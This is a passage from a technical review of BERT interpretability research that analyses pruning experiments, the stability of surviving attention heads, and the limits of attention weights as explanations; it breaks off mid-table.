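Chen and colleagues studied the same question at the same time, using only magnitude pruning. Their loop was more thorough because, after every step, they reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned again before choosing the next 10% to remove. At the highest level of pruning that still gave a winning ticket, random subnetworks scored far lower on most tasks, including MNLI. The winning ticket scored 88.9 on QNLI, 88.2 on STS-B and 53.8 on CoLA, compared with 61.9, 21.0 and 9.6 for a random subnetwork. The choice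 of weights mattered less when little was pruned. On the three tasks for which they compared all levels, random pruning came close to their method only at 10% to 20%, if at all.

They also kept the winning structure and changed the weights. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 82.6% to 61.0% with new random values, and to 70.1% with the pre-trained values shuffled within each layer. So the distribution of the weights helps a little, but most of the benefit depends on each weight being in its original position.

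Chen and colleagues counted a subnetwork as a winning ticket if its score was within one standard deviation of the full model's. A reviewer of their paper thought this standard reasonable for language tasks but objected to the term "winning ticket" because the original definition was stricter. The choice of standard matters most on RTE, where the full model's standard deviation was 3.6 points.

In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) pruned before fine-tuning instead. They removed the smallest weights from a pre-trained BERT over 10,000 steps of further pre-training, continued pre-training for another 90,000 steps to let the model recover, and then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. In a variant, they set the same weights to zero but let them change during fine-tuning, which also ran for more epochs. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

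| Weights removed | Smallest weights | Smallest weights, free to change again | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| 40% | 86.7 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 84.9 | 71.6 |
| 90% | 73.4 | 77.9 | 65.7 |

The variant separates two reasons why pruning might hurt. A pruned model loses what the deleted weights had learned, and it has less room to learn something new. Up to 60% pruning, the variant does no better than ordinary pruning, so the damage comes from lost information. Beyond that, the reduced room also matters, but it explains only part of the damage. Even models that could retrain the deleted weights and fit the training data as well as the full model did worse than it on new examples. Fine-tuning on a GLUE task evidently can't replace what BERT learned in pre-training.

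Gordon and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the choice of weights to prune by less than 6%, although they had expected it to reveal which weights a task needs. Magnitude pruning therefore keeps mainly the weights that pre-training made large. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the subnetwork they selected with BERT's pre-training task, predicting hidden words, trained as well on every other task as a subnetwork of the same size selected for that task. Subnetworks selected with a GLUE task mostly transferred less well.

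Although clear, these results don't single out any attention heads, because when Gordon and colleagues removed 60% of the weights, every head lost between 55% and 65% of its own. Structured pruning does leave some heads as survivors, but in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, those heads were hardly better than the others once the model was retrained.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

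Prasanna and colleagues used the same development data to compute the importance scores, decide when to stop pruning, and evaluate the finished subnetworks. They did this partly because GLUE's test labels are not public, and partly because they wanted to find the heads and MLPs that matter most for one particular set of examples. They expected these heads and MLPs to show best what BERT learns in fine-tuning. In the later summary, they describe their interest as BERT's "reasoning strategies" rather than generalization.

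The scores of the good subnetworks are probably too high because the masks were chosen and scored on the same development examples. The selection can exploit chance features of those examples, especially on a dataset as small as RTE. The same heads might also not be the best ones on new text, and Prasanna and colleagues say they do not expect the subnetworks to generalize to other data. One could test this by choosing the masks on half of the development data and measuring the scores on the other half.

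The main finding holds despite this objection. Selecting and testing on the same data favors good subnetworks over random ones and should disadvantage bad ones. If random subnetworks still score within a few points of good ones, the true gap is probably no larger. However, the selection could explain part of the remaining gaps, such as 0.89 against 0.77 on QNLI.

Prasanna and colleagues also describe the bad subnetworks as the worst possible selection for the data, which is too strong. The pruning loop removes parts step by step according to an approximate score and never searches for the worst combination. On several tasks, parts that survived pruning make up a large share of each bad subnetwork.

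### Redundancy, an insensitive score or easy tasks

Random subnetworks could do so well for several reasons, which have different consequences for interpretation. If BERT is redundant, most subsets of its heads and MLPs contain the information a task needs, and no particular head explains the result. If the components differ but the importance score is too insensitive to detect the differences, there may be specialized heads that this kind of pruning cannot find. Prasanna and colleagues mention both possibilities and consider a third, that GLUE is so easy that almost any large model can learn it.

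The best independent evidence for redundancy among heads comes from Budhraja and colleagues, who deleted heads at random and kept all the MLPs. With 90% of the heads gone, BERT still reached 75.1% on MNLI and 81.8% on QNLI after fine-tuning, compared with 83.7% and 91.7% for the full model. They also checked whether a few of the remaining heads compensated for the deleted ones. The weights of those few should then have changed more than the others during fine-tuning, but the changes were about the same across all the remaining heads.

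Some layers may have more redundant heads than others. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that heads in the higher layers of large language models typically matter less, because the token vectors there are so similar that attention is nearly uniform. Budhraja and colleagues saw no such pattern in BERT. Deleting all heads in the top six layers left 81.0% accuracy on MNLI, and deleting those in the bottom six left 79.3%. Deleting the heads in middle layers was worse than deleting equally many in the top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons.

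Pruning a fine-tuned BERT to a random subnetwork lowers its MNLI score from 0.84 to 0.64 before retraining, so redundancy can't mean that its heads are interchangeable as they stand. The remaining parts may hold the same information in a form that the rest of the model doesn't yet use, or they may relearn much of the task from MNLI's large training set. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

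When tested as pruned, without retraining, good subnetworks did better than random ones on all eight usable tasks, and random ones did better than bad ones. The importance score therefore reflects something about which parts the fine-tuned model depends on, although it had the advantage of being tested on the data used to compute it. It doesn't predict well which parts can be retrained. That is not surprising, since the score is computed with all other components fixed, and retraining changes them. But *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* points out that judging heads after retraining is also problematic, because if the other heads adapt too much, they no longer correspond to the heads of the original model.

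A different score might also separate the heads better. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scores a head by how much its individual links between tokens contribute to the model's decision. By this measure, BERT's important heads were highly correlated between datasets for similar tasks. With Prasanna and colleagues' score, by contrast, the good subnetworks for the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, shared fewer heads than those for MRPC and MNLI. Agreement between datasets shows that a score is consistent, but not that the heads it selects would train better than others.

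Prasanna and colleagues think easy tasks are the more likely reason even bad subnetworks do well, partly because the surviving heads vary between seeds and do not stand out for potentially linguistic attention patterns. Other studies also found that the task matters. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) reports that removing small weights does steadily more damage as tasks get harder. In Gordon and colleagues' experiments, increasing pruning from 40% to 80% lowered scores by 3.2 points on QQP and 9.3 on CoLA, where the pruned model apparently gave the same answer to every sentence.

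But the ease of the task can't explain the result on MNLI, where a bad subnetwork scores 0.80 and a randomly initialized one 0.63. MNLI clearly requires some of what BERT learned in pre-training, and the bad subnetwork has enough of it to match the good one. However, that bad subnetwork also contains about half of the surviving heads. On SST-2, a bad subnetwork with practically none of the surviving heads scores 0.86, against 0.87 for the good one, but random weights already reach 0.78. STS-B comes closest to avoiding both problems, since random weights reach only 0.14 and the bad subnetwork includes only about an eighth of the surviving heads. The good subnetworks scored 0.75 there and the bad ones 0.61, but with standard deviations above 0.2 and only five runs, that difference could easily be chance.

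## Attention patterns and stability of the surviving heads, 2020

Prasanna and colleagues also examined which heads survived structured pruning. They reasoned that if the good subnetworks do well because they hold linguistic knowledge, pruning should leave much the same heads every time BERT is fine-tuned on a task, since every run starts from the same pre-trained weights. The heads that survived most consistently should also have attention maps that could reflect linguistic relations. The team concluded that neither prediction held.

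### Survival across five runs

The heat map that Prasanna and colleagues published for QNLI shows how many of the five runs each head survived. The calculation in the last column of the table assumes that the runs are independent and that every head has a 59% chance of surviving each one, the average for QNLI.

| Runs survived | Heads, observed | Heads, if survival were random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 10 |
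| 4 | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 26 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 | 17 | 2 |

To summarize such counts, they used Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond chance. Here each run "rates" every head as kept or removed. Kappa is

**κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)**

where Pₒ is the share of decisions on which two runs agree, averaged over all pairs of runs, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. On QNLI, two runs agree on 66.3% of the heads, and chance alone would give 51.7%, so κ is 0.146 / 0.483, or 0.30. A κ of 1 would mean that all five runs kept the same heads.

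The paper gives a range of 0.15 to 0.32 for all tasks. That range can't include WNLI, where one run kept every head and the other four kept none, which gives −0.25.

For yes-or-no data like these, kappa is close to the share of the variation that comes from differences between heads. The rest comes from the same head surviving in some runs and not in others. Prasanna and colleagues were therefore right that survival depends more on the seed than on the head. In a later summary, they report that about 70% of heads survive in some runs and not in others. On QNLI the figure is 67%, but it would be 92% if survival were random. The heads are therefore far from interchangeable, since many more than expected always survive or never do. Of the 17 that never survive, 11 are in layers 10 and 11.

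They also report that Cochran's Q test did not show significant similarity among the five masks for a task, although some pairs of masks were significantly similar. This result adds little because the test, in its usual form, checks whether the runs keep the same proportion of heads. A significant result therefore indicates a difference, and a non-significant one doesn't establish similarity. The test would find no difference between two runs that each kept 72 heads, even if they had no head in common.

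They attribute the instability to most importance scores being low and close together. In the first pruning step on CoLA, for example, only a few heads stand out. Suppose 60 heads have scores between 0.10 and 0.15, and the loop has to remove 14 heads. A new seed changes the scores slightly, so the loop removes a different set of 14. It then computes new scores for the remaining model, so a small difference in the first step can grow in later ones.

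Magnitude pruning gave much more stable results. The share of weights that a given head kept typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across seeds. This is a weaker kind of stability because it concerns how many weights a head keeps, not which ones. Each head probably keeps mostly the same weights across seeds, however, because Gordon and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes which weights are largest.

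### Super-survivors and chance

Prasanna and colleagues call the heads and MLPs that survived all five runs for a task "super-survivors". Some heads will do this by luck. If every run kept a random half of the 144 heads, 144 × 0.5⁵ = 4.5 heads would survive all five. If every run kept 70%, 24 would. These two figures are only illustrations, but the same calculation works with the average number of heads that actually survived:

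| Task | Heads surviving a run, average | Super-survivor heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 95.0 | 40 | 18 |
| CoLA | 92.2 | 34 | 15 |
| MRPC | 89.4 | 28 | 13 |
| QNLI | 85.2 | 31 | 10 |
| QQP | 78.2 | 23 | 7 |
| STS-B | 76.8 | 24 | 6 |
| RTE | 74.0 | 11 | 5 |
| SST-2 | 67.0 | 19 | 3 |

Every task has at least twice as many super-survivors as chance would produce, and SST-2 has about six times as many. The chance figures are, if anything, too high, because fewer heads survive every run by chance when the number kept varies between runs. On RTE, that number had a standard deviation of 36. Some of the 40 super-survivors for MNLI still probably survived by chance, and any analysis of super-survivors includes them.

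A few heads survive on nearly every task. Head 1 in layer 4 survived 39 of the 40 runs on the eight usable tasks, and head 12 in layer 2 survived 37. These are the two heads that Kovaleva and colleagues had found to matter for STS-B and RTE. Their attention maps link words that occur in both input sentences. So two of the most stable heads in BERT do have a recognizable function, but it is word matching rather than grammar. They must also do something else, because both survived every run on CoLA, where the input is a single sentence.

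Head 10 in layer 8, which Clark and colleagues found best at linking objects to their verbs, survived pruning in 27 of the 40 runs, compared with 23 for the average head. One head is limited evidence, but pruning evidently did not single it out.

### A stable function in unstable heads

The step from unstable heads to a lack of linguistic knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose two heads both link objects to verbs, and the model needs only one of them. Each run prunes one of the two, depending on small differences in the scores. If both are equally likely to survive a run, each has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving all five, so the chance that either becomes a super-survivor is only about 6%. Every good subnetwork would still contain a head that links objects to verbs, but a comparison of head positions would miss this stability.

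Something similar happens in models trained separately from scratch. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares versions of Pythia, a family of text-generating models, that differ only in their random seed. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared in all of them after about 1,000 training steps, but in different places. The comparison with BERT is loose because fine-tuned copies of BERT start with identical heads, whereas head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models.

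*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that in GPT-like models, heads in the middle layers varied most from one training run to the next. The token vectors to which all heads and MLPs add their output varied much less. In deeper layers, the unstable heads had more influence within their layer, so instability is poor evidence that a head is unimportant.

A fairer test of the first prediction would compare the functions of the surviving heads across runs. For example, one could count how many heads that link objects to verbs survive each run, and check whether any run removes them all.

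### Classifying the attention maps

To test the second prediction, Prasanna and colleagues sorted the attention maps of both the super-survivors and all 144 heads into the five shapes that Kovaleva and colleagues had described. They preferred this to probing classifiers, which are small models trained to detect a particular linguistic property. A probe can miss a property that is there, and detecting a property doesn't show that the model uses it. They considered map shapes cruder but more reliable. But finding a particular shape doesn't show that the model uses it either.

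They ran 100 development examples from each task except WNLI, which has no super-survivors, through the fine-tuned models and classified the resulting maps with small convolutional networks. For ordinary attention maps, they trained a network on the 400 maps that Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled, and it reached an F1 of 0.81. For maps of norm-weighted attention, they labelled another 600 maps and trained a second network, which reached 0.74.

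Super-survivors had considerably more block and vertical maps than BERT's heads in general, but no more heterogeneous ones. The later summary describes the increase slightly differently, as one in block maps and mixed vertical and diagonal maps, but also reports no increase in heterogeneous maps. Fine-tuning hardly changed the mix of shapes, so the result holds both before and after BERT learns the task.

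Norm-weighting changed the patterns less than one might expect. On most tasks, 30–40% of the super-survivors' maps were still diagonal. Vertical maps also remained common on three tasks, apparently QNLI, MRPC and QQP. Norm-weighting should remove the columns that idle heads produce at [SEP], so the remaining columns suggest that special tokens or punctuation do contribute to the output on these tasks. Prasanna and colleagues could not explain why this was less true of MNLI.

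### The size of the correlations

The correlation between whether a head was a super-survivor and whether it had heterogeneous maps was 0.015 for ordinary attention and 0.025 for norm-weighted attention, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that each property accounts for about 0.02% and 0.06% of the variation in the other, respectively.

On average, 18% of the heads are super-survivors, meaning they always survive pruning. If half of all maps were heterogeneous, a correlation of 0.015 would mean that about 51.6% of the super-survivors' maps were heterogeneous, compared with 49.6% of the other heads' maps. A correlation of 0.025 would correspond to a gap of about three percentage points. Whether a head is a super-survivor is therefore practically useless for predicting whether its maps are heterogeneous.

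The true correlation could be somewhat larger than the measured 0.015. The paper does not give a margin of error or the number of observations behind its correlations. If each of the 144 heads counts once for each of the eight tasks, there are 1,152 observations. Even if these were independent, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.07, which would mean a gap of about nine points under the same assumptions as before.

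Classification errors also hide part of any real difference between super-survivors and other heads. If the network recognized 80% of heterogeneous maps and correctly rejected 80% of the others, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 6, and a measured gap of 2 points would mean a true gap of just over 3. Errors at the same rates in both groups can't reduce a strong relation to a correlation of 0.015, but errors that differ between the groups could.

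### Linguistic heads with other shapes

A bigger problem is that heterogeneous maps may be the wrong thing to count. Prasanna and colleagues call the share of these maps a crude upper bound on potentially interpretable patterns, but heads with other attention shapes can also follow linguistic relations, so the true share could exceed that bound.

They write that the many diagonal maps among important heads seem redundant. But Pande and colleagues found that most of BERT's syntactic heads are also local, so some of these diagonal maps may follow grammatical relations.

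Vertical maps can hide grammar as well. In the best head for objects, objects attend to their verbs, and words other than nouns attend mostly to [SEP]. For a sentence with one object, the map would show a strong column at [SEP] and a single bright cell outside it, and a classifier that has to choose one shape would probably label it vertical. Pande and colleagues, who allowed a head to have several roles, counted 73% of BERT's heads as attending to special tokens, and many of these had another role too. Norm-weighting should help by fading the column, but the correlation with norm-weighted maps was still only 0.025. This objection therefore weakens the result for ordinary maps more than the result for norm-weighted maps.

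Heads with block maps are less likely to have an undetected grammatical role, because block heads in the same study overlapped only marginally with syntactic or local heads. The extra block maps among super-survivors are therefore reasonable evidence that some heads survive for reasons unrelated to grammar.

Analyzing only super-survivors may also understate how many surviving heads are linguistic. If two heads share a function, neither is likely to survive all five runs, so most super-survivors will be heads whose function no other head can perform. BERT may store grammar redundantly, which would help explain why it still performs well after pruning. If so, grammatical heads should be rare among super-survivors even if every good subnetwork depends on some of them. Comparing the attention maps of all surviving heads in a run with those of all deleted heads would avoid this bias.

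Voita and colleagues had found that the last heads to survive pruning in a translation model did have recognizable roles. Prasanna and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the models and to the methods of pruning and interpreting heads. The results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do, because Voita and colleagues also counted attention to the neighboring word as a role, and many of BERT's surviving heads with diagonal patterns would have had a role by that definition.

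### Small networks of super-survivors

If super-survivors were uniquely valuable, a network made only of them should train better than other networks of the same size. Prasanna and colleagues compared these networks with bad networks, built from the heads and MLPs least likely to survive, and with random networks, drawn from the remaining heads and MLPs. Unlike their main experiment, this design is meant to keep the three kinds of network from sharing parts. The table gives the scores after retraining.

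| Task | Super-survivors: heads, MLPs | Score | Random | Bad | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 40, 4 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| QQP | 23, 3 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 19, 2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| MRPC | 28, 4 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| RTE | 11, 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| WNLI | 0, 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| QNLI | 31, 5 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
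| CoLA | 34, 9 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| STS-B | 24, 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

On six of the nine tasks, the random and bad networks did nearly as well as the super-survivors. The paper concludes that unique linguistic information required by GLUE does not explain why the super-survivors survived.

Three of the six ties are not informative. On WNLI there are no super-survivors, so the comparison is between three empty networks. On RTE all three networks score below what always guessing the most common answer would, and on MRPC they barely exceed it, so none of them learned much. Of the remaining ties, on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, the one on MNLI is the most convincing, because even a larger BERT with random weights reached only 0.63 there. About a quarter of BERT is evidently enough to reach 0.75 on MNLI, and the choice of quarter hardly matters.

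The super-survivors scored clearly higher on the other three tasks, but for two of these the comparison can't have worked as described. On CoLA they include 9 of the 12 MLPs, so a network that shares no parts with them could have only 3, not 9. On QNLI, three separate networks with 5 MLPs each would need 15, more than the 12 available. Some of the weaker networks must therefore have had fewer MLPs or reused parts, and fewer MLPs could explain a lower score.

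STS-B doesn't have this problem. There, 24 heads spread over all 12 layers and one MLP score 0.80, compared with 0.89 for all of BERT, while other networks of the same size fail almost completely. This is the study's best evidence that particular components matter, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any part of BERT would work. The experiment doesn't show what makes these components special. They may link matching words in the two sentences, which would help with judging similarity, or they may be easier to train together.

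Without retraining, the super-survivors perform poorly. They score 0.34 on MNLI, which is chance level, and 0.54 on SST-2, so they cannot match the fine-tuned model's performance by themselves.

### Heads shared between tasks

Prasanna and colleagues also found no tendency for similar tasks to have similar good subnetworks, although one would be expected if the subnetworks reflected linguistic knowledge. For example, MRPC shares more heads with MNLI than with QQP, even though MRPC and QQP are both paraphrase tasks.

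Most of that difference comes from the size of the subnetworks. MNLI keeps 95 heads and QQP keeps 78, so any other task will share more heads with MNLI. If MRPC's 89.4 heads were selected independently of the other tasks' heads, MRPC would share 89.4 × 95 / 144 = 59 heads with MNLI and 49 with QQP. The table compares these chance figures with the actual overlap for several pairs of tasks.

| Tasks | What they judge | Heads shared | Expected by chance | Difference |
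|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC and QQP | both paraphrase | 52.2 | 48.5 | 3.7 |
| MRPC and MNLI | paraphrase, entailment | 64.4 | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| MNLI and RTE | both entailment | 55.0 | 48.8 | 6.2 |
| MNLI and SST-2 | entailment, sentiment | 50.4 | 44.2 | 6.2 |
| CoLA and SST-2 | grammaticality, sentiment | 49.6 | 42.9 | 6.7 |

The conclusion still holds after the correction. Beyond the overlap expected by chance, two entailment tasks have no more heads in common than an entailment task and a sentiment task, and all the differences are small.

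Six of the usable tasks give BERT two sentences to compare, while CoLA and SST-2 give it one. In total across all pairs of two-sentence tasks, the super-survivor heads overlap 2.2 times as much as chance would give, compared with 1.3 times for pairs that include CoLA or SST-2. MNLI and MRPC, for instance, share 17 super-survivors, when chance would give about 8. The most consistent heads therefore do reflect the task, but they seem to reflect its input format more than the kind of judgment it requires. That would fit heads that compare words across two sentences.

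The measured agreement between tasks also depends on the method. *Self-Attention Attribution* found strong agreement between similar tasks by correlating the heads' scores directly. A pruning mask instead reduces each score to keep or prune, which exaggerates small differences when most scores are nearly equal. The paper's attribution scores were also competitive with a gradient-based importance score for pruning, so the greater agreement did not come with a worse ranking.

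### Linguistic knowledge or easier optimization

The study rules out the claim that the heads which pruning selects most consistently for GLUE tasks are much more likely than others to have heterogeneous maps, so one can't cite such maps as the reason these heads survive. Some of these heads may still help process grammar, and grammar may be spread over several heads. Prasanna and colleagues say that linguistic information could lie in combinations of heads and MLPs, which they did not examine. Clark and colleagues' results make this plausible, since all of BERT's attention maps together identified far more grammatical links than the best single head.

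"When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning" suggests that BERT's success may have more to do with "optimization surfaces" than with specific pieces of linguistic knowledge. An optimization surface is a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location, the height is the loss, and training moves downhill. Earlier work had proposed that pre-training leads BERT to wide, flat valleys, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Fine-tuning would then succeed from many starting points, including a BERT that has lost a third of its heads. In support, the paper cites a finding that training LSTMs on music helped them learn language afterwards, so the benefit of pre-training need not come from knowledge of language.

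The study did not measure the loss landscape, so this remains a conjecture. It is also compatible with BERT having linguistic knowledge, since pre-training may make BERT easy to fine-tune because its vectors already represent what words mean in context. A general ease of training can't be the full explanation, because the bad subnetworks from magnitude pruning, which consist mainly of BERT's smallest pre-trained weights, did no better than random weights.

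On QNLI, magnitude pruning left every head with between 40% and 59% of its weights, which suggests a simpler explanation for why it matters so little which heads remain. If the large weights hold most of what BERT learned in pre-training, this knowledge is spread fairly evenly over the heads, and a random selection of heads keeps a proportionate share of it. A few heads could still have clear linguistic functions, but BERT's score on an easy task would depend little on them.

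## What attention weights leave out in a transformer, 2020 to 2022

Prasanna and colleagues looked at norm-weighted as well as ordinary attention because a token with a large weight can still contribute little to a head's output. By 2022, researchers had found several other reasons a word's attention weight may not match its influence on the model's output. A head can produce the same output with different weights, and the vectors it attends to already mix information from many words. A word with high attention may make the model's prediction less likely. A model can also learn to rely on a word while giving it almost no attention.

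### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and measured the length of each token's transformed vector, which a head multiplies by the attention weight. In an average head, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22% of their mean. In the head where they varied most, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

For [SEP], the vector's length tends to cancel the attention weight, as Clark and colleagues' "no-op" idea requires. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69, where −1 would mean that a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector. It was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

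BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in a way that attention maps do not show. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity is almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). Two words can therefore get the same attention weight even though the rarer one contributes more.

Norm-weighting probably makes only a modest difference for most pairs of ordinary words. If a head gives one word a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.05, the second word's vector must be more than 12 times as long as the first's to contribute more. That may be why norm-weighting changed the shapes of the super-survivors' attention maps less than one might expect.

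### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. For long inputs, they proved that it does not. A toy head whose vectors have only one number each shows why. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3:

| | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
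| Original weights | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Alternative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Alternative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The middle token can receive all the attention or none without changing the output, because its value is the average of the other two.

The same thing happens in BERT when the input has more tokens than the head has dimensions. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors of all the tokens. Each row has 768 numbers, but the head first compresses every token to 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows can be linearly independent. If a is the list of attention weights for one token, the head's output is aT. Adding a change c to the weights leaves the output as it was, and gives valid weights, if

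**cT = 0**, **Σ cⱼ = 0** and **aⱼ + cⱼ ≥ 0** for every token j

With 128 tokens, c has 128 unknown numbers. The first condition gives at most 64 independent equations, and the second adds one more. That leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions in which the weights can change. The third condition limits how far the weights can move but doesn't rule out any direction, because softmax weights are always above zero and a small enough change keeps them there. The head's output stays exactly the same, so everything that later layers compute from it also stays the same.

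The proof has limited force for the pruning experiments. It guarantees alternative attention weights only for inputs of at least 66 tokens, and the paraphrase pairs in MRPC's development data average 58. It also doesn't guarantee that the alternatives differ much from the original weights. If a head gives 99% of its attention to the previous token, the other weights are close to zero and can hardly fall further, which rules out large changes in many directions.

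*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also objects that the proof ignores how a head generates its weights. With that step included, whether the output determines the weights depends strongly on the size of the keys. Roughly, this is because the head turns a query of 64 numbers into an output of 64 numbers for a given input, so there is generally no continuous range of queries that all give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to adversarial attention in recurrent networks on similar grounds.

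Brunner and colleagues also proposed a remedy, "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out when the head multiplies them by T. In the toy example, this leaves weights of about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which still give an output of 2 but no longer sum to 1. In other cases, some effective weights are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version in which the weights remain a probability distribution.

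On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective attention removes the peak at [SEP] in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with the evidence from vector norms. But effective and ordinary attention are identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, so effective attention can't correct a misleading [SEP] column in a typical MRPC example. Norm-weighted attention can still correct it because it works on inputs of any length.

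### Positions that stand for many words

From the second layer on, a head attends to vectors that already mix several words. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing on the MRPC dataset by calculating how strongly each hidden vector responds to a small change in each input token, as a share of its total response. The median share for the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after six and 10.7% after twelve. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

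Yet the original word is still recoverable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to reconstruct each token's starting vector from its vector in the last layer. The result was closer to the correct token than to any other in the same input 93% of the time. The vector at "cats" still identifies its position as that of "cats", although most of what affects it comes from elsewhere. This supports the claim that a head links verbs to their objects, since the positions can still be distinguished, but not the claim that a large weight on "cats" in layer 10 measures the influence of the word "cats".

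Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by following attention back through the layers to the input. They first average the heads in each layer into one map, W, and then give half of the total weight to each token's old vector, to account for the residual connection:

**A = 0.5W + 0.5I**

where I is the identity matrix, in which every token attends only to itself.

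Suppose a two-layer model reads [CLS], "key" and "cabinets", and uses the final vector of [CLS] to predict whether the next verb is singular. In layer 1, every position gives 0.6 of its attention to "key" and 0.2 to each of the other two. In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.6 to "cabinets" and 0.2 to each of the others. With the residual connection included, the weights are:

| Position being updated | From [CLS] | From "key" | From "cabinets" |
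|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "key" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "cabinets" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the share of information that moves along a link. It multiplies the weights along each route from the final [CLS] to an input word, then adds the products, which is the same as multiplying the attention matrices. For "key", the three routes give 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35.

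Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the largest amount that could flow from one end of the network to the other. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the total for "key" is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7. In deeper models the routes share pipes, so finding the total requires a maximum-flow algorithm to avoid counting the same capacity twice.

| Measure for the final [CLS] | [CLS] | "key" | "cabinets" |
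|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rollout without the residual connection | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rollout | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Flow | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The last layer's attention map gives high weight to "cabinets", but the vector at that position already contains a good deal of information from "key". Without the residual connection, attention rollout overcorrects, because it counts only what attention put at the "cabinets" position and leaves out what was already there. Attention flow values do not sum to 1, because the method calculates the maximum flow for each word separately.

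Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They compared the methods' scores with gradients and with the effect of replacing each token with an "unknown" marker. They also tested the methods on a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment on SST-2. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Measure for [CLS] | Verb number, replacement | Verb number, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
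|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout to the last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow to the last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the small model, rollout and flow do much better than the last layer's attention map, but the first layer's uncorrected attention weights do nearly as well. This fits the idea that mixing causes the problem, since the first layer attends to vectors that attention has not yet mixed. In DistilBERT, none of the methods agrees much with the gradients, so mixing can't be the only problem there.

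Both methods still rely only on attention weights. They ignore the MLPs and the lengths of the vectors, and they assume that the residual connection always counts for half. They treat a large weight on [SEP] as a large transfer of information, even if the head took almost nothing from that token. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of these simplifications, and a later study, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), presents its results as describing the rollout calculation rather than the exact hidden vectors.

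*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticizes Abnar and Zuidema's evaluation, which compared their methods only with raw attention and judged them by scores from the same network. The paper's method adds gradients and produces a separate map for each possible class. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so it can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

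### Words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a phrase made a prediction more or less likely. For example, a restaurant review may mention "good service" but describe the food as "horrible garbage". If a model classifies the review as negative, the first phrase made that prediction less likely and the second made it more likely, but a heat map of attention weights shades both in the same color.

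*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* measures how often this misleads. For each input, the test takes the word with the largest explanation weight, removes it and records the change in confidence:

**ΔC = f(x) − f(x without the word)**

where f is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. If the weight is positive but ΔC is negative, the word was holding the prediction back, and the test counts a violation. The study averaged over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting the attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

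The study also multiplied the attention weights by their gradients, which show whether more attention to a word would raise or lower the predicted class's score. To find out why this helps, it tried the size and the sign of the gradient separately:

| Explanation weight | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
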